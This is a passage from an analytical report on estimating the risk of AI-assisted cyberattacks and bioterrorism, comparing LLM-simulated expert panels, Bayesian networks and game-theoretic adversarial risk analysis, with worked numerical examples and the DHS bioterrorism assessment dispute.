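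The language model had also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, these errors compound. If the number of groups and the number of attempts are both 70 per cent too low, their product is only 9 per cent of what it should be. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

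The language model made other mistakes that people mostly avoided. It sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although it was told that the system could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that it may have based its predictions on how relevant each task was to the attack. Its five characters also agreed with one another more than the nine humans did, possibly because they were too alike. The human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes as AI improved, but the language model showed no such pattern, so it may miss the extreme outcomes that matter most for catastrophes.

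*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports better results. In one comparison, a panel of simulated experts came closer to a human panel than two human panels came to each other. (Mario Fritz, a co-author, also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) This favours simulated experts, but it also shows that human panels are an inconsistent standard to measure them against, and matching a human panel doesn't establish accuracy when nobody knows whether the panel is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising but notes that public tests of AI forecasting have not yet covered the technical questions that matter for AI risk.

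Speed and cost are the strongest arguments for using them. A language model can produce thousands of estimates whenever a new benchmark appears, and anyone can repeat the exercise with the same prompts. But if the model is wrong about some aspect of cyberattacks, the estimates from all five characters are likely to contain the same mistake.

### The same scenario with AI

The language model's most likely values for the ransomware scenario rise modestly at most steps:

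| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
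| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The other four tactics hardly change. Multiplying these values as in the baseline gives a success rate of about 10 per cent with the AI of late 2025 and 13 per cent with the stronger AI. Yearly damage rises from about $100 million to roughly $240 million and then $550 million, a more than fivefold increase overall, although no single factor doubles.

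Murray and colleagues divide the credit for such an increase among the factors by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. A factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the total for all the factors. They use absolute values so that a factor that falls gets a negative share. This method avoids the earlier problem of each capability's credit depending on which others are already in place. With the values in the table, the higher success rate accounts for more than half of the increase with late-2025 AI. The larger number of groups accounts for about a fifth of that increase, and about a third with the stronger AI.

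These products are only a rough guide, and Murray and colleagues themselves call it unsound to combine most likely values from different experts. Their simulation gives a most likely success rate of 1.6 per cent with late-2025 AI. This can't be compared with the baseline of 6.4 per cent to conclude that AI makes attacks fail, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the 1.6 per cent is the peak of a lopsided distribution that runs from 0.4 to 15 per cent. For yearly damage, the simulated 90 per cent range with late-2025 AI is about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, a far larger difference than any effect of AI in the table.

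### How the nine models differ

| Attacker | Attack | Total risk with AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Redirecting a company's payments by email fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three people | Stealing data and demanding money | Higher |
| One to three people | Stealing and selling login details | Higher |
| Criminal group | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
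| Criminal group | Ransomware at a small company | Higher |
| Criminal group | Ransomware at a large company | Lower |
| Capable state | Sabotage of a smaller electricity supplier | Higher |
| Capable state | Sabotage of a larger electricity supplier | Higher |
| Most capable state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

Risk is higher still at the saturated setting. The AI of late 2025 helps amateurs most, but beyond that there is no clear relation between an attacker's skill and how much AI adds. The cause of the increase varies by scenario. The number of attacks grows most in the email fraud and data theft scenarios. In the data theft scenario, current AI doesn't improve the chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker is not the largest cause of change in any scenario, because the language model predicted that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would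 hold attackers back.

The study's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics where AI helps most, and the detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. Even these tactics contribute a lot in some scenarios and nothing in others.

Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets. For ransomware, the models suggest that it doesn't, because more groups attack small companies but hardly any more attack large ones. For electricity, the number of attackers grows more for the larger supplier than for the smaller one, but successful attacks grow less.

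The two scenarios where risk falls are the least convincing. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder elite attackers, for example by misleading them. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more even than the baseline, which can lower an average for no good reason. Suppose the baseline for some loss is $10 million with a 90 per cent chance and $100 million with a 10 per cent chance, an average of $19 million. If the simulated expert estimates that AI makes the typical loss slightly worse and gives a range of $10 million to $14 million, the average falls to about $12 million. That is a drop of more than a third, and it happens only because the new range leaves out the rare $100 million loss.

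The espionage campaign described earlier also counts against the espionage result. GTG-1002, the group behind it, used AI for most of its work despite the AI's false results. One campaign can't show how much AI raises the risk of espionage, but it is hard to reconcile with a fall in that risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and think the models are better suited to comparisons, such as which steps to defend first. But even the comparisons between scenarios rest mainly on one language model's estimates. A shared bias in those estimates would distort the comparisons least if it affected every scenario equally. The tendency to narrow the ranges affects scenarios unequally, because it lowers the estimate most where the baseline was most lopsided.

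### Evidence that runs in both directions

SaferAI's networks calculate forwards, from benchmark scores to damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, want to know when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they propose using Bayesian networks to combine several kinds of evidence and to revise the risk estimate as more arrives. Like Murray and colleagues, they are dissatisfied with thresholds that only describe a capability, such as OpenAI's "High" rating for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations.

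Their case study is phishing, and an invented example on that subject shows what a network can add to a product of steps. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI model makes phishing substantially more profitable. Researchers then test the model, and it writes very persuasive emails. The analyst expects that result 80 per cent of the time if the model really does make phishing more profitable, and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The probability rises to

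(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.53.

A year later, recorded losses from phishing have not gone up. The analyst would expect this 40 per cent of the time if phishing had become more profitable and 80 per cent of the time if it hadn't. The network combines this evidence with the test result, which had raised the probability, and the probability falls back to about 0.36.

A model that multiplies the steps together cannot incorporate the second piece of evidence. If its predicted losses turn out to be wrong, the analyst has to decide by hand which factor to change. SaferAI's simplified networks have the same limitation.

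Someone still has to supply the 80, 40 and 30 per cent, so the network doesn't reduce the need for expert judgement. The calculation here also treats the two pieces of evidence as separate. If the researchers had designed their test around the same emails that caused last year's losses, the network would count some of the evidence twice. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single definitive threshold, and whether a probability of 0.36 is intolerable depends on what is at stake.

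### Asking for the final answer directly

In an online discussion of SaferAI's models in 2026, one critic suggested dropping most of the steps. Instead, an analyst could show experts a new AI model, tell them everything it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The critic expected this to be more accurate than asking about one tactic at a time, for three reasons.

First, experts who see the whole AI model know much more about it than they could learn from two benchmark scores. Second, multiplying fixed factors leaves out considerations that could completely change the answer. Defenders may spend more once losses grow, the easiest targets may already have been hit, and profitable attacks may attract many more attackers. An expert who estimates the total can take all of this into account. The third reason is a reply to SaferAI's finding that experts reached agreement more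 easily on narrow questions. The critic argued that if experts agree on every factor and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the risk model, and the analyst has only hidden their disagreement by choosing the model for them.

Jakub Krys, who answered for SaferAI, accepted that the models treat defences as fixed and factors as independent. But he doubted that asking experts directly for a total would solve the problem, because the answer depends so heavily on what each expert imagines. In his experience, experts interpret even very narrow questions differently. If asked for a total, they might have quite different attacks in mind, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about what the question meant. He also valued seeing where the risk comes from, which a single figure can't show. A textbook on the subject cites several older studies in which breaking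 a question down improved people's estimates, though he allowed that they may not apply to AI. He would like SaferAI to try both methods and use the direct answers to correct the detailed ones.

The critic is right about agreement, and the ransomware workshop supports the point. The experts' most important disagreements were about how the whole system behaves, namely what limits the number of criminal groups and whether more time would mean more attacks. Krys has the better case on what a defender can do with the answer. Williams and colleagues asked experts directly about epidemic risk. The median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several capabilities. A fivefold increase is a reason for concern, but the figures don't show whether to spend money on screening customers, watching laboratories or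 restricting AI models.

The accuracy of past expert forecasts gives little support to either side. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed some 80 specialists on weapons of mass destruction. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29 per cent. No attack occurred, but something with a 29 per cent chance fails to happen about seven times in ten, so this doesn't show that they were wrong. It is still a reason for caution about direct estimates of rare attacks, because specialists who spend their careers on a threat may overestimate it, and the error can take decades to discover.

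By contrast, experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the epidemic survey, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The forecasts in GovAI's worm survey also soon looked too slow.

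Both methods can avoid the error about AI progress by asking what would follow if AI had a certain skill, without asking when it will. SaferAI's experts answered questions of that form, and experts given a finished model would do the same. Neither method prevents experts from misjudging how often people attack, but breaking the question down at least produces a separate number for this, which others can compare with police records.

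Researchers could test the two methods against each other on ransomware, because companies and investigators count the losses every year. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, somebody can look for the error. One panel could estimate next year's losses directly, a second could estimate the factors, and the actual losses would show which came closer. The more accurate method would deserve some trust for common crimes. The result is much less certain to apply to an attack that happens once in a century, because the experts in the ransomware test would have years of similar attacks to learn from.

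## Why an attacker's choice is not a random event

Years of attack data help a forecaster only while attackers keep making the same choices. If companies close one way into their networks, or a new AI model makes another way easier, attackers can switch methods, and the old frequencies may no longer apply. Nuclear engineers rarely have this problem, because strengthening one pump does not make the pump next to it fail more often.

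The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The failure rate of a component does not respond to the analyst's plans.
2. An attacker's choice of route does respond to what defenders do and to the tools available.
3. An analyst who compares defences, or compares the world with and without a new tool, therefore cannot hold the probabilities of attack fixed.

El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, also starts from the conclusion that the probability of an attack must be conditional on the defender's actions if an intelligent adversary can see them.

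### Three routes

Suppose attackers have three routes to the same goal, which succeed 10, 6 and 2 per cent of the time. In the past, 80 per cent of attacks used the first route and 10 per cent used each of the others. The average success rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 8.8%.

A defender then makes the first route much harder and cuts its success rate to 1 per cent. If attackers keep dividing themselves among the routes as before, the average becomes

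0.8 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.6%,

and the defence seems to prevent more than four-fifths of successful attacks.

Before the defence, an attacker who always takes the best route would have succeeded 10 per cent of the time. With the defence in place, that attacker moves to the second route and succeeds 6 per cent of the time, so the defence prevents only two-fifths of successes. Another attacker also looks for the best route but won't act unless the chance of success is above 8 per cent. The defence prevents all of that attacker's successes, because 6 per cent is too low for them to try.

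A new tool can cause the same kinds of error. The last column of the table shows what happens if AI raises the success rate of the third route from 2 to 9 per cent after the defender has acted.

| Attacker | At first | First route defended | Third route then made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old shares | 8.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Takes the best route | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Takes the best route, but only above 8% | 10% | No attack | 9% |

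The tool adds 0.7 percentage points in the first row, 3 in the second and 9 in the third. A capability test would show the same improvement in all three cases, because it measures only how much better the third route has become.

### The Homeland Security dispute

American risk analysts argued for years about how a government assessment of bioterrorism treated attackers' choices. According to the National Academies, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first such assessment in January 2006 to meet a presidential requirement. DHS used an event tree in which some branches represented terrorists' decisions. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for those branches, much as an engineer might supply a valve's failure rate.

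DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and detail far beyond what the data could support. It also questioned how DHS represented terrorists. In a draft that DHS (2008) quoted in its reply, the review committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee wanted DHS to work out what terrorists would do from their aims and from what they could see of American defences. It also advised in the draft that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

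DHS answered that the analysts had taken the terrorists' intelligence into account. They had discussed the terrorists' objectives and decision-making when estimating probabilities, and one committee member had defended this practice at a meeting in February 2007. DHS also criticized the committee's alternative, which assumed that terrorists would choose whatever did the most damage. DHS argued that terrorists were unlikely to know which early choice would do the most damage, because the US government had spent a decade modelling the consequences of attacks and still could not always predict them. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS saw no data on those.

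DHS's third defence was that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities in the first. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the event tree. But both analyses ranked the threats as they stood, so their agreement doesn't show that either could predict how terrorists would respond to a change in defences. In public, DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that it found credible and substantiated.

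Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Steven Bennett, who managed the assessment, wrote a 2010 article with four others defending the general approach. Its lead author, Barry Ezell, had helped write a technical note for DHS's reply. Gerald Brown, who had sat on the review committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox wrote a response to the article.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The 2010 article recommended a formula that DHS and many of its contractors used:

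risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds, given that it occurs × consequence of success.

Analysts call the three terms threat, vulnerability and consequence. The formula multiplies its terms, as the formulas for AI misuse do, but it uses a single probability in place of the number of attackers and attempts.

Cox criticised the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence in 2008. One of his objections, summarised in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), is that the terms may be correlated, and that ignoring the correlation can reverse a ranking. Suppose guards at one site are distracted in half of all weeks. An attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time in those weeks and 20 per cent in the others, so the site's average vulnerability is 50 per cent. A second site's vulnerability is always 60 per cent. If both sites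 face equally many attacks and the damage would be the same, the second appears to be at greater risk. But attackers who watch the first site will strike only when the guards are distracted, and will succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the first site is at greater risk.

The formula gives the right answer if the analyst enters 80 per cent, because that is the chance of success given that an attack occurs. But to know that figure, the analyst has to know how attackers choose when to attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success passes some chosen level. A patient attacker sets the level high, attacks rarely and usually succeeds, while an impatient one attacks sooner and fails more often. The target's vulnerability therefore depends on which of them is attacking, even when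 its defences are the same.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox give two examples in which attackers read the defender's analysis. In one, the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender is probably ready for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work, and carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore never happen, whatever the ranking. In the other, the attacker is unsure what will work and copies the attack that the defender rates most likely to succeed, so any ranking comes true, even one drawn at random.

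Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both problems, but attackers can also do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 if it protects against one plan, or to 200,000 if it protects against both. An attacker with no further information will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

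Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A. The expected deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures, are:

| Defence | Attacker cannot test B | Attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Strong against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
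| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes between the second and third rows, even though neither plan has become easier and the attacker hasn't read anything the defender wrote. A defender who considers only the first column will leave plan A open to an attacker who has just discovered that plan B won't work.

By Brown and Cox's numbers, letting the attacker test both plans raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 per cent, without any testing, to 72 per cent. Testing does lower the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 per cent, because the attacker sometimes finds that neither plan works and gives up, but every attack that goes ahead then succeeds. These numbers don't support Brown and Cox's further claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can test both plans.

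Attackers may also know something about themselves that the defender can't see in the records. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented data on two types of attack:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

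Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers have mostly used it, so a defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that type A is the greater weakness. If the defender closed off type A and everyone switched to type B, the overall success rate would rise from 29 per cent to about 49 per cent, whereas the defender would have predicted 11 per cent from the bottom row. The elite figure for type B comes from only 11 attacks, so even a real analyst with the whole table could not be confident of it. But an elite group that had tried type B and seen it work would have a reason to switch.

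### Can a probability describe a choice?

Ezell and his co-authors, as Brown and Cox quote them, took for granted that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and an earthquake. On this view, a probability measures the analyst's uncertainty and doesn't imply that the terrorist chooses at random. For example, a chess player can think an opponent is 70 per cent likely to castle next, even though the opponent will choose the move deliberately.

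This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deliberate acts cannot have probabilities. It answers some parts of the argument above better than others.

The first premise holds, although operators can change how often a pump fails, for instance by maintaining it badly. The pump still doesn't search for the operators' mistakes, and nothing in the reply contradicts this.

The two sides differ only in degree on the second premise. DHS agreed that terrorists make intelligent choices but doubted that they know enough to choose well. If attackers do not notice that a route has become harder, they will keep using it, and the fixed shares will be right for a time. How long probably depends on how much attackers lose when an attempt fails. A criminal who sends thousands of fraudulent emails learns within days that a trick has stopped working, but a group that spends years preparing one attack may not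 find out until it fails.

The conclusion also holds if a probability depends on what the analyst knows, because it should then change when the analyst learns that the defences have changed. In the example of three routes, 80, 10 and 10 per cent may accurately describe the analyst's uncertainty before the first route becomes harder. Afterwards, the analyst should revise those figures unless there is a reason to think that attackers will not respond to the change.

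The analyst also cannot work out the new figures from the old ones. If the 20 per cent of attackers on the second and third routes stay there, the share of would-be attackers who succeed depends on what the other 80 per cent do. It is 1.6 per cent if they all keep to the first route, 0.8 per cent if they all give up, and 5.6 per cent if they all move to the second route. The record of past attacks is the same in each case, but the highest remaining risk is seven times the lowest.

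Ezell and his co-authors were right that an analyst can assign probabilities to a terrorist's choice, and the committee was right that the analyst has to derive them from something. A careful expert does this mentally, but has to repeat it for each defence under consideration, and nobody else can check the reasoning. Game theory and adversarial risk analysis attempt to put that reasoning on paper. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as a remedy for conventional risk analysis, which it says cannot model an adversary's strategic thinking.

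Ezell responded to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. In their rejoinder, Brown and Cox argue that analysts cannot consider what only the terrorists know, and that trying to may be worse than useless. This goes too far, because in their own example of plans A and B, the defender can calculate a 60 per cent chance of an attack by plan B without knowing how the attacker's research will turn out. The defender does need to know that such research is possible. Otherwise, the defender cannot tell whether the probability of plan B is 100 per cent (no research), 60 per cent (research on B alone) or 42 per cent (research on both, with a preference for A if both would work).

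Brown and Cox also cite evidence that forecasts of hostile behaviour are poor. One source is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose forecasts they describe as slightly worse than random guesses. That result does not apply to everyone, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments produced the first superforecasters. The other source, which bears more directly on fixed shares, concerns a US military programme that aimed to predict political crises with 80 per cent accuracy. Its evaluators found that a naive model came close to that figure by relying largely on what had happened in the previous period. By construction, that model missed every new outbreak of conflict and every end to one. A forecast based on attackers' choice of routes last year would similarly do well until a defence or a tool changed, which is when someone would need the forecast.

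### Attacker numbers in models of AI misuse

SaferAI's cyberattack models leave out one such response, because Murray and colleagues do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

The models do include some increase in attackers, because their experts estimate how many more groups would attack with AI's help. But the models don't link that estimate to the success rate. In a simulated year, an unusually high success rate doesn't bring more attackers, except where the same expert expected both.

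In SaferAI's baseline ransomware scenario, ten criminal groups each collect about $2 million a year in ransoms and together cause about $100 million in yearly damage. If their success rate doubled, each group would collect about $4 million. Yearly damage would rise to about $200 million if there were still ten groups, but to about $400 million if the number of groups grew in proportion to income, to 20.

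That is probably too simple. The critic of SaferAI's models who suggested that higher profits would attract attackers also expected defenders to react and easy targets to run out. To include all these effects, an analyst would need to estimate how strong each one is.

The baseline of ten groups has a related weakness, because the fractions used to calculate it describe past choices, like the 80, 10 and 10 per cent in the invented example. The last of these fractions is the share of otherwise suitable groups that get in by the route the scenario assumes, about 10 of 32. If AI made that route much easier, the other 22 groups could also start using it, which would more than triple the number of attackers in the scenario even if no new groups turned to crime. Part of that increase would not be new risk, because the same groups would be making fewer attacks by other routes. An analyst who modelled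 only this scenario would count the whole increase as new risk.

Righetti's epidemic model roughly allows for this kind of response by doubling two of its three attempt rates. The factor of two is a judgement, but a reader can see it and replace it.

### Choosing between kinds of weapon

Attackers can also choose between entirely different kinds of attack, which most models of AI misuse treat in separate scenarios. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews that asked biosecurity practitioners with decades of laboratory experience why biological attacks are so rare. They are rare partly because biological weapons are hard to make and partly because they suit few purposes. An attacker cannot control when a disease spreads or whom it reaches, and vaccinating their own side first would be hard to hide. Olvera argues that for almost any practical aim, a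 bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

This matters because AI can help with those other attacks too. Olvera accepts that language models make some steps towards a biological weapon easier, including non-biological steps such as planning. But better planning also helps a bomber. If AI improves every option, attackers have no obvious reason to switch from the one they already prefer, and a large improvement in biological capability might lead to few additional biological attacks.

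Biological attacks may have been rare mainly because people expected to fail, or because an uncontrollable weapon is no use to them. AI that makes success more likely should lead more people to try if the first explanation is right, but should make much less difference if the second is. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and a single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

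Even where difficulty is the reason, attempts might not increase steadily. Suppose an attacker wants to cause as many deaths as possible. A conventional attack has a 50 per cent chance of killing 20 people, an average of 10 deaths. An epidemic would kill a million people but has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, an average of one death. If AI raises that chance to one in 200,000, the average is five, and the attacker still chooses the conventional attack. At one in 50,000, the average is 20, and the attacker switches. In a model with a fixed rate of attempts, the risk of an epidemic would rise fivefold and then fourfold. For this attacker, it stays at zero after the first improvement and appears only with the second. If AI also made the conventional attack certain to succeed, both options would average 20 deaths, and the attacker might not switch.

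Real attackers are unlikely to calculate so exactly, as DHS pointed out about terrorists in general. The example also depends on an unusual aim. The practitioners' reasons matter most to people who want something specific, such as a change of government or a ransom, and matter little to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately and has no side to protect. Such people are rare, but they account for much of the concern about epidemics, and we can learn little about them from an average over all violent groups. Olvera also acknowledges that the calculation could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or if economic upheaval left more people wanting to do harm.

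### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had aims of this unusual kind, as well as money and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. In 1990, after its candidates lost badly in a national election, the cult began trying to spread disease. It tried again in Tokyo in 1993. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone.

By then the cult was also working on chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995 it released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

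By the summer of 1993, all of the cult's attempts at mass killing had been biological, and all had failed. If an analyst had known this record and assumed that the cult's mix of weapons and its success rate with each would stay the same, the analyst would have predicted more biological attacks and no deaths. That prediction would have been wrong because the failures gave the cult a reason to put more effort into another weapon.

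The case also doesn't fit a model in which the attacker always takes the most promising route. Such an attacker would probably not have started with biological weapons, and the cult's scientists were slow to recognise how badly they were doing. The leader's fascination with particular weapons seems to have mattered as much as any comparison of the options. Even after the cult had found a route that worked, it kept trying biological weapons, making another failed attempt at a Tokyo station only days before the subway attack. An analyst who expected it to switch completely to the working route would have missed that attempt, and one who assumed fixed shares for each route would have missed Matsumoto.

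The timing of the subway attack was also partly a response to the authorities. The cult had learned that the police were about to raid its premises and hoped that an attack in the centre of Tokyo would disrupt them. The planned raid therefore probably brought the attack forward, and it may have made the attack less deadly because the cult had to prepare its weapon in a hurry.

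## Methods that model the attacker's decision

To predict how attackers will respond to a new defence or tool, an analyst needs an account of what they want and the money, effort and risk each option involves. The methods in this section use that account to calculate the attacker's choice. They differ mainly in how much the analyst has to know about the attacker.

Take an invented attacker with two routes to the same goal. Route 1 succeeds with probability 0.10 and costs 4 units of money or effort. Route 2 succeeds with probability 0.06 and costs 1. Success is worth V to the attacker, in the same units, so the expected payoffs are

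route 1: 0.10V − 4

route 2: 0.06V − 1

no attack: 0.

### Decision trees

A decision tree resembles an event tree but has two kinds of branching point: chance nodes, where the analyst supplies probabilities, and decision nodes, where someone makes a choice. The disputed Homeland Security assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance nodes. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, argue that they should be decision nodes, because terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities. Treating their decisions as chance can change the ranking of risks and understate the total risk.

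The analyst solves the tree by working backwards from its ends, averaging the payoffs at each chance node, weighted by their probabilities, and keeping the branch with the highest payoff to the attacker at each of the attacker's nodes. If V is 50, route 1 is worth 1 and route 2 is worth 2, so the attacker takes route 2 and succeeds 6 per cent of the time. If AI doubles the success rate of route 1 to 0.20, that route becomes worth 6, the attacker switches to it, and the attacker's success rate rises from 6 to 20 per cent. An analyst who had modelled the choice of route as a chance node, and had given route 1 a probability of zero because this attacker never took it, would have predicted no change.

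This procedure requires the analyst to know V, the costs and the chances of success as the attacker sees them, and to assume that the attacker always takes the best option. It therefore predicts one option with certainty, and a small change in V can change the prediction. For example, it predicts that an attacker with a V of 74 will take route 2 and one with a V of 76 will take route 1.

### Games in which the defender moves first

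A defender choosing among several defences has to work out how the attacker would respond to each one. The defender then picks the defence for which the predicted harm plus the cost of the defence is lowest. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, work through a small case. A company can protect an information asset at a cost of 100, and a successful attack would cost it 200. An attack costs the attacker 100 and pays 200 if it succeeds, which happens 80 per cent of the time without protection and 20 per cent of the time with it. The attacker's expected payoff is

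0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 without protection, and

0.2 × 200 − 100 = −60 with it.

The attacker will therefore attack only an unprotected asset. Protecting the asset costs the company 100, while leaving it unprotected costs 0.8 × 200 = 160 on average, so the company should protect it. If the company had assumed a 50 per cent chance of attack whether or not it protected the asset, it would have estimated the cost at 120 with protection and 80 without, and left the asset unprotected. Using a fixed probability omits the main benefit of protection, which is that it deters the attack.

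A defence can make the attacker worse off and still raise the chance of a successful attack. In the two-route example with V at 50, suppose the defender closes route 2. The attacker's best payoff falls from 2 to 1, but the attacker switches to route 1, and the chance of a successful attack rises from 6 to 10 per cent.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, add a third move. The defender first invests, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The attacker observes the investments and attacks as effectively as possible. The defender then responds as well as those investments allow. The solution also shows which attack would follow a given investment, so intelligence agencies know what signs to look for.

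However, an attacker who cares only about effectiveness would ignore costs and take route 1 from the start. A defender who planned for that attacker would spend money protecting route 1, which an attacker with a V of 50 would never use. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, argue more generally that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection against opponents more ruthless and calculating than real ones.

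When the attacker can see the defence, only the defender needs to know the other side's aims. When neither side can see the other's choice, analysts usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. The standard version assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. Terrorists and criminals work hard to keep others from knowing their aims and beliefs. There may also be several equilibria, with no clear reason to expect one over another.

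### Rules that allow for mistakes

Real attackers misjudge their chances or stick with what they know. A probabilistic choice rule allows for this by giving better routes a larger share of attacks without giving the best one everything. The most common, called the logit rule, sets the probability of option i at

P(i) = e^(λuᵢ) / (e^(λu₁) + e^(λu₂) + …),

where each u is a payoff and λ measures how closely choices follow the payoffs. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. If λ is very large, the attacker nearly always takes the best option.

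With V at 50 and λ at 1, the attacker takes route 1 about 24 per cent of the time and route 2 about 67 per cent, and otherwise does nothing. The overall success rate is 6.4 per cent. If AI raises the success rate of route 1 to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises to 19.7 per cent. With λ at 0.1, the same improvement raises the overall rate only from 5.5 to 10.8 per cent. An analyst can estimate λ for ransomware by observing how criminals respond when a method becomes more or less profitable. There are too few attempts at catastrophe to estimate λ for them in this way.

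An older rule, which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema used in 2002 to forecast terrorist threats, makes each option's probability proportional to its expected payoff. It needs no λ, but its results depend on where the analyst sets zero on the payoff scale. In the example, payoffs of 1, 2 and 0 give probabilities of one third, two thirds and zero. Adding 10 to every payoff makes the probabilities almost equal, even though the attacker's preferences haven't changed.

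Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that the proportional rule contradicts its own premise, because someone who maximises expected payoff would certainly choose the best option. The objection is sound if the analyst assumes that attackers don't make mistakes, but weaker if the rule is meant to describe attackers who do.

The results of both rules also depend on how the analyst divides up the options. If the analyst lists two near-identical versions of route 2 separately, the logit rule with λ at 1 raises route 2's total share from 67 to 80 per cent, although the attacker has gained no new option. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same weakness in people's judgments of diagrams of car trouble.

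### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combined statistical risk analysis with game theory. The analyst advises one side, usually the defender, and assumes that the attacker has definite aims and beliefs which the defender doesn't know. The defender's uncertainty about them produces a probability for each attack. When the attacker can see the defence, the procedure is:

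1. For each possible defence, list the attacker's options.
2. Choose probability distributions for what the attacker values and for the chances of success that the attacker believes in.
3. Draw one set of values at random and find the best option for an attacker who has them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an option comes out best is its probability under that defence.
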